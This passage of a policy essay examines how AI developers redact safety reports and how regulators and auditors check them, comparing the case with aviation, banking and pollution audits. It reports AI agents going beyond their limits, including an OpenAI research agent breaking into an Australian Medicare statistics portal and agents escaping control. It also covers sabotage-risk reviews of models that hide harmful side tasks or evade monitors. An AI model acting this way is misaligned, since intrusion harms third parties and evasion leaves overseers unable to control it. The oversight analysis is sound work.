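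Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires anyone to swear that a redaction is justified. An affidavit costs very little to produce, and a manager who might have to defend it under oath will probably think harder about whether a passage is secret or only unflattering.

The affidavit deals with commercial secrets. Information that would help a saboteur, such as the arrangement of alarms and guards at a plant, comes under separate security rules, which require the company to protect much of it. The two claims are easier to check separately, because judging the harm to a company's business takes different knowledge from judging the help to an attacker. AI developers often combine them. If a company redacts a passage about its monitors for "safety and commercial reasons", a reviewer is left unsure which claim to test.

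After inspecting a plant's security, the commission usually publishes only the cover letter of its report. The public can learn from it whether inspectors found a problem, but the letter doesn't describe the problem in a way that would give attackers much help.

### Candour in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped making the same mistake at the same airport six weeks earlier. That crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

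The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme the next year to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead, under the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove details that could identify anyone and return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported. NASA then has no record of who sent the report.

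A person who files a report is protected in two ways. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it will still record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspend a licence. This waiver applies only if the person filed the report within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and it was the person's first proven violation in five years.

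NASA publishes much of what it receives in a public, searchable database of anonymised reports, and retells the most instructive ones in a monthly newsletter. It also sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. But nobody verifies most reports, and because filing is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is.

The system has collected more than two million reports, but that alone doesn't show that protection made people more willing to report, because air traffic also grew and filing became easier. Denmark offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it changed its law to let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment, and made failure to report an offence. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up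 from 15 the year before.

Much of that increase came from minor events that nobody had previously counted. Losses of separation, where aircraft come too close to each other, are a fairer comparison. Controllers had reported about 15 of these the year before, and now reported between 40 and 50. The rise presumably came from more reporting rather than more danger in Danish skies. But the new duty to report took effect at the same time as the protection, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

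Aviation is therefore fairly good evidence that people say more when they don't fear punishment. But the argument doesn't fully apply to AI developers, for several reasons.

NASA's reporting system for pilots hides the name but publishes the event, whereas a developer that defends confidentiality as a way to encourage candour usually wants to withhold the event as well. Anonymity would also be harder to arrange for developers, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a neutral body had published an anonymous report about a company whose biological filters had been off for some 50,000 contractors, most people in the industry could have narrowed it down to two or three companies, and staff at those companies could have worked out which one it was.

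Pilots and AI companies also have different incentives. A pilot gains nothing from misreading an altimeter and may die as a result, so waiving the penalty is unlikely to make pilots careless. A company can save money by running a weak monitor, or release a model sooner by cutting a test short. If reporting the weakness were enough to escape penalties, the company might decide that reporting it is cheaper than fixing it. The pilot also already knows about the mistake, while a company often has to spend money to find its own, and immunity for what it reports gives it only a limited reason to look.

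The FAA treats airlines differently from pilots for roughly these reasons. Under its voluntary disclosure programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately, and fixes the problem fully to the agency's satisfaction. That programme would be a better model for a developer's filings, and the pilots' system would suit the developer's engineers better, since they could report to a neutral body without their employer's permission. On a team of six, however, colleagues might well guess who had made the report.

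### Anthropic's rules for its own redactions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include candour. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many of the justifications will be very general.

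Some of the checks are internal. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and they can complain, anonymously if they like, when they think the company has broken its policy. For its April 2026 document on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also let technical staff outside its stress-testing team read the redacted text. Two hundred readers make a cover-up much harder, although they all depend on the company for their income.

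Outside review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". The report must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

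That is a sensible test of whether a redaction matters, and stricter than anything in the state laws. But the people who apply it are the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Below the capability threshold, Anthropic could redact a report until it was useless to the public without being required to get an outside review.

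The Trust can close that gap by asking for a review, a power it has had since 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). It must also approve the reviewers. The Trust let the August report pass without a review, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least ask for one next time. A review could usefully have started with the incident that Anthropic redacted in full. Mythos 5, the model that had rated the incident so informative, had access to internal messages, documents and code when it reviewed the draft, according to The Next Web.

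When a full outside review takes place, Anthropic promises to give the reviewers the report within a week of the board receiving it, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company may withhold text from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and the policy expressly rules out withholding text merely because it is sensitive. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

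Reviewers must also answer four questions about the redactions:

- what kind of material the company removed, and how much
- whether they agree with its stated reasons
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether anything removed bears on the reviewers' own disagreements with the report

### What METR found behind the redactions

METR has answered these questions about two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly undermines the company or others in a way that later leads to catastrophe.

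METR had both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how one model generation differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest was complete. It agreed that the redacted material was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought that publishing it would have done little for safety or transparency, or even done some harm.

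Only one group of redactions affected METR's own conclusions. It removed details of how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Without those details, readers couldn't fully check the claim that the newer models were not dramatically more capable. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed, and readers of the final report at least learn that METR received an estimate, which METR couldn't verify directly.

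The early 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 was more detailed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the fifth was partly about the company's operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for the company without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

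METR, an informed outsider with access to the full text, found the marked redactions broadly honest in both reports it reviewed. That is much better evidence than exists for most developers, but it covers only two reports, and METR's contracts gave Anthropic a say over publication, including a general veto over the 2026 review.

The more serious problems METR found were in places where nothing had been redacted. In 2025, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Reading the full text would not have revealed this, because Anthropic itself didn't know.

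Anthropic privately told METR several things that its Opus 4.6 report didn't contain. An automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also said that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had flaws, and that the model was probably less good at this than reported. The correction was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic should have published any of this, because it was reviewing what the company had cut from the report, not what it had never included.

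The clearest example comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The Anthropic section had no redactions for METR to judge. The section's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

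In fact, five people had first given answers that implied it might. Anthropic said so in the model's system card and contacted all five to clarify what they meant. But it told METR privately that one never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and said the company should have reported one unclear answer and 15 people who put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

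METR also criticised the survey itself. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a large risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It relied largely on its own tests and on the months in which the public had used the model without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

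This case is much more like the 11 antidepressant articles than a redacted page, so a reader who worried only about redactions would have missed the error. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it supplied the facts that exposed the error.

### Evidence that redactions are honest

If a developer removes only what is commercially valuable, its cuts should fall on good and bad news at about the same rate. An auditor with the full text could check. Suppose a report contains 40 findings about the company's monitors, 20 reassuring and 20 worrying, and the company redacts ten of them as trade secrets. If the choice had nothing to do with how the findings looked, about five of the ten would be worrying. The chance of finding nine or more is

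[C(20,9) × C(20,1) + C(20,10)] / C(40,10) ≈ 0.004

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A result that unlikely, about one in 240, wouldn't prove bad faith, but the company would have some explaining to do.

The test doesn't work for safety redactions, because a flaw in a monitor is both bad news and useful to an attacker. Even an honest company would redact mostly bad news. It would differ from a dishonest one by publishing the redacted passages after the repair, when most of the reason for secrecy is gone. A developer could give each safety redaction a date or condition for release, and outsiders could count how many passages it later published. Anthropic published an account of its contractor gap once it had turned the filters back on, which is the kind of disclosure to look for.

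Both checks require knowing everything the company could have reported. Turner and his colleagues could work out that 94% should have been 51% only because the FDA had a list of the trials. No comparable list exists for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely allows readers to tell whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. A developer could fix this by registering each important test with a regulator or an outside evaluator before running it, along with the threshold it would treat as worrying. The registry could stay confidential for as long as necessary. Someone could later check how many unfavourable results had reached the public, and in what form.

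A published count of proposed, rejected and narrowed redactions would also give readers some evidence of how critically a reviewer assesses them. Companies under Europe's drug policy lost most of their arguments about commercial secrecy, which shows that the agency was reading their proposals critically. If an outside reviewer approves every redaction a developer proposes for several years, the developer may be scrupulous or the reviewer may be lenient, and the approvals alone won't show which.

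The redacted text would be the strongest evidence of whether confidentiality protects safety or hides weakness. AI training methods go out of date quickly, and a detail worth protecting in 2025 may be common knowledge by 2028. Developers could commit to publishing their old reports without redactions after two or three years, except for passages that an independent reviewer still considered dangerous. Anyone could then compare the redacted text with the company's stated reasons for withholding it.

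## Whether regulators act on what they learn in confidence

A developer's complete and honest report protects nobody if no official reads it, or if the officials who read it can't make the company change anything. Banks and insurers have produced both public and confidential documents for years, and their record gives some idea of what supervisors do with the confidential ones.

### Paired reports in banking and insurance

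The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. Each bank submits a plan with a public section and a confidential one to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). European insurers do something similar under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, which have applied since 2016.

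| | Public document | Private document |
|---|---|---|
| US resolution plan | Main subsidiaries and business lines, summary finances, foreign operations, who is in charge of resolution planning, and the strategy in outline | The strategy step by step, the cash and capital each subsidiary would need, how the subsidiaries depend on each other, and obstacles to the plan |
| Solvency II | A yearly report on the insurer's performance, governance, risks, valuation methods and capital | A report under the same five headings with more detail, including strategy and projections; due in full at least every three years |

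Under Solvency II, an insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave information out of its public report, and must state in the report that it has done so and why. The supervisor can't give permission to leave out information about the insurer's capital. If an insurer falls significantly short of its main capital requirement and doesn't produce a realistic recovery plan within two months, it must immediately publish the size of the shortfall.

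The resolution plans show that regulators can act on a confidential document and show the public that they have. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that the plans of five of the eight largest American banks were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, and gave the banks until October to fix them. Four did, and the regulators barred the fifth, Wells Fargo, from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it had fixed its plan, which took until April 2017. The public never saw the confidential sections, but knew which banks' plans had fallen short, the deadline for fixing them and the restrictions placed on Wells Fargo.

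### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision on 28 April. It reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

Supervisors had known about some of the problems for at least sixteen months when the bank failed. In November 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed its supply of cash, and in May 2022 they issued three more on its board, risk management and internal audit. The bank had also broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued no formal finding on this until November 2022.

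The review gives several reasons why supervisors didn't force the bank to act. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, which moved it to a different supervisory team with stricter standards, and the move took a long time. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own rules had lowered the requirements for banks of its size. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In August 2022, supervisors began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed.

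Customers and investors knew none of this, because American rules treat supervisory findings as confidential and forbid banks to disclose them. The Federal Reserve published the supervisors' letters with its review seven weeks after the bank failed, too late for customers and investors to act on them.

Earlier publication might not have saved the bank. Its published accounts already showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, and most depositors took no notice. They rushed to withdraw their money when the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Publishing the 31 findings might only have started the run sooner.

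The best argument for secrecy in bank supervision is that disclosing a weakness could cause a run on the bank. That argument mostly doesn't apply to AI, because customers can't make a developer's models more dangerous by all leaving on the same day. A regulator could also publish that a finding exists and how old it is without saying where the weakness is.

### What published stress tests added

Bank regulators publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. American regulators first did so in May 2009, for 19 large banks. Ten of them had to raise a total of about $75 billion.

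Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital before the stress test results were published, but not how much. Shares fell further when the capital shortfall was larger than expected. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), found unusually large price movements and heavier trading when later results came out, especially for riskier banks. They found no sign that analysts did less research because the regulator was publishing results.

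These studies show that the results told investors something new, but they don't show that publication made banks safer. In a 2014 review of the theory, Goldstein and Sapra warned that banks might adjust their business to pass the test instead of reducing their real risks. A published result can also be wrong. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the European test of July 2010. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

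Stress-test results are useful to outsiders partly because a regulator sets the same scenario for every bank. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so publishing more of their results would be much less useful for comparing companies than the banking studies might suggest.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation in September 2020, and much of it concerns what the FAA knew.

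Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early, when it was a limited system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. Boeing later made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The training officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

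Boeing kept other facts to itself. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis was based on pilots responding in four seconds. In 2017 Boeing also learned that a warning light for disagreement between sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft, but it didn't tell the FAA until after the first crash.

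The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Some of them knew about the simulator result and didn't tell the FAA. AI regulators depend on developers even more heavily, since developers run nearly all the tests and write the reports.

In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

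### The failures that didn't happen

Defenders of confidential supervision reasonably reply that a list of famous disasters like this one makes supervisors look worse than they are. When a supervisor privately persuades a bank to hold more capital and the bank doesn't fail, nobody investigates, so the success is left out.

Economists have tested this by comparing banks that got more supervision with similar banks that got less. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) relies on the Federal Reserve's regional offices supervising the largest banks in their own district most closely. A bank that ranks near the top in one district would rank much lower in another, so banks of the same size can get different amounts of supervision. The closely supervised ones had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and didn't grow more slowly or make less money.

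Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a natural experiment in bank supervision. In 1983, the office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners didn't go with it. While the office was short of staff, the savings banks it supervised took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them later failed.

This is fairly strong evidence that confidential supervision can work. Neither study shows that confidentiality is why it worked, since both compare more supervision with less. The examiners in both studies could also visit the bank, read its loan files and give it orders. An office that receives a summary every three months and can't ask for the document behind it can't supervise as closely.

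### The AI authorities in December 2026

| | People and expertise | Powers | Filings received | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | An emergency agency; SB 53 created no specialist AI unit within it | Reviews incident reports and can pass them on; can't impose fines | Incident reports and internal-use summaries have been due since January 2026; no public count | None publicly known; the Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI |
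| New York's DIGIT | One full-time appointee announced in September, with help from other financial regulation staff; more hires planned | Can make rules and register developers | Registrations due by 1 January 2027; internal-use summaries after that | None; the law isn't yet in force |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 for all its work; a panel of 60 outside experts | Can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine | Frameworks and model reports from the code's signatories; replies to its questions; no public count | Requests for information; no fine |

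OES has the weakest position. Under SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, the office must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public. It may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of California's, even if that rule doesn't require developers to tell the state about incidents.

Much of what happened in 2026 may never have reached OES. The law didn't cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high threshold for what developers must report, though the law's category for models that deceive their developer might still cover some of these cases. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents, according to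 CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena can compel the sort of evidence that OES has no express power to demand.

California may soon change this. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing, state safety standards and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Only months earlier, shutdown requirements had lost support, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

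New York's office has barely started. It is getting help from Department of Financial Services staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI, and WRFA reported in September that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months. The new centre at Binghamton University, which will help to review frameworks, has $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reported that a spokesperson declined to give details when reporters asked how the state would act against companies that don't register.

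#### Four months of questions from Brussels

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) says the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, and is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

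Confidential reporting to the European Commission seems to have worked at first. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them about their models' hacking incidents before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. Each request must set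 a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to the Mondaq article.

The Commission didn't name the companies at first. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP, later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies more questions by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, so it had probably been following the subject closely.

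On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Four months of questions isn't slow for a new regulator facing an unprecedented case and uncertain law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, though Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares,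 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and most of that period has passed.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The AI Office's planned test environments would let it check some of the test results, but wouldn't show what a company does with a model it never releases.

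The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

#### California's first annual report

The first public sign of what OES has done with its filings should be the report due on 1 January 2027, which is listed in the State of California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). OES must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) described these as published reports, but the act only requires OES to send them to the legislature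 and the governor.

The report could easily mislead. Almost any description of an incident could identify the developer, so OES may decide it can give little more than the number of incidents. That number could be zero after a year of widely reported incidents if developers concluded that none met the definition.

The act also requires information only about incidents that OES has reviewed. If OES received ten incident reports and reviewed two, it could satisfy the law by reporting on those two, and the legislature wouldn't learn about the other eight.

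### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case shows how long each stage of reporting can take. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from government documents.

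| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
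| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June, which was still the date in America.)

For the first 54 of the 97 days between the breach and its public disclosure, apparently nobody knew about it, including the Australian security agencies. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. The company then took 29 days to tell the government, and it emailed an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. The government took another 14 days to tell the public. Officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

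OpenAI missed an obvious chance to disclose the breach earlier. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach wasn't among them. Under the framework, cases that affect someone outside the company go on a "Slow Track". Waiting is reasonable while a victim fixes a flaw, but by 16 September the victim had known for only five days and OpenAI had known for at least 35.

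If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident under American state law, OpenAI would have had to report it sooner. Assuming OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August in California and by 15 August in New York, at least two weeks before it was made. But both deadlines run from discovery or later, and the longest delay came before discovery. The report would also have gone to a US state rather than to the foreign government concerned, and SB 53 doesn't mention passing reports to foreign governments or to victims.

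### Making inaction visible

Regulators seem to behave differently when outsiders can see what they do. A 1989 law required American bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders, which they had kept private. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could see. Banks under orders lost deposits and failed faster. An AI regulator that had to publish its orders might also act faster, but spend too much time on whatever was in the news.

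A regulator could start by publishing how many filings it has received, how many it has read and how long that took. It could also publish how many findings it has opened, how many it has closed and the age of the oldest one still open, none of which would reveal anyone's trade secrets. The number still open is not enough by itself. If one office opens 60 findings in a year and closes 50, while another opens 12 and closes two, both end the year with ten open findings, but the first is probably doing its job and the second may not be.

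Even when a regulator publishes totals, its neglect of a single company can go unnoticed. The FDIC publishes the number of banks on its confidential list of problem banks every quarter without naming them, and nobody could have identified Silicon Valley Bank from that number. For the most serious findings, a regulator could use a deadline like the one in Solvency II. A developer that hadn't produced a credible plan within, say, 60 days for fixing a serious weakness would have to disclose publicly that the weakness exists, then publish the details after fixing it. This would give the developer a strong reason to fix the problem quickly and prevent the regulator from quietly leaving it unresolved for sixteen months.

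In American accident investigations, regulators face deadlines too. When the National Transportation Safety Board recommends a change to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, the department has 90 days to say whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons if it refuses. The board publishes each recommendation with its current status, such as "Open, Unacceptable Response". AI evaluators that found serious flaws could send recommendations to the regulator on the same terms, and the public could see which ones went unanswered.

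Legislators can also read material that the public can't, or demand its release. Australians know about the daily inbox check and the nine days it took to reach the Prime Minister's office partly because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents. The minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Neither the White House's model reviews nor California's internal-use summaries comes with a duty to report to legislators, so legislators may find it hard to learn whether any California official has read the summaries.

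## Whether auditors can be independent of the developers they examine

Outside auditors could do some of the checking that regulators lack the staff for. But a developer usually chooses its own auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and often pays for the audit. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, most of them textile plants.

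### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring a yearly environmental audit of factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The court had foreseen conflicts of interest, so it limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years with a client, and it let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

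These safeguards didn't achieve much. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board to test whether different incentives would produce honest reports.

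They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
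- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had a second team back-check some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare the team's measurements with the auditors' reports. The approximate shares below are based on the researchers' estimates across eight pollutants.

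| | Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | Readings that back-checks found within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors had chosen false readings that were low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. For particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the back-checks.

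Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old. So the old system's main problem wasn't that it attracted dishonest auditors, and stricter vetting would probably not have fixed it.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Those factories risked the most from an honest report because the board saves its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten factories in the sample. A developer would have less reason to respond to an honest audit if no authority could act on it.

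Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A generous flat fee doesn't stop a factory from adding a bribe. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if factories can still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

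Two differences matter for AI. Auditors in Gujarat measured quantities that have a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement days later by the same method. Some claims about AI models allow this too. Suppose an auditor checks a sample of 300 serious violations by a developer's AI agents and wrongly records that the monitors caught ten that they had missed. A second evaluator then rechecks 60 of the 300 at random. The chance that the recheck includes none of the ten errors is

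C(290,60) / C(300,60) ≈ 0.10

The second evaluator would therefore have about a 90% chance of coming across at least one of the errors. Since the first auditor can't know which 60 will be rechecked, they would have good reason to be careful with all 300. But a recheck can't settle whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, because two honest evaluators could disagree about that.

The other difference is scale. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because there were hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. There are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations are able to examine them.

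Still, the old Gujarat system is a reason to worry about audits of AI developers. Audits were compulsory, and audit firms had to be certified and rotated, yet auditors falsely reported more than a quarter of the readings as compliant. Illinois's audit requirement has the same basic structure, since the developer hires the auditor.

### Why the United States inspects its auditors

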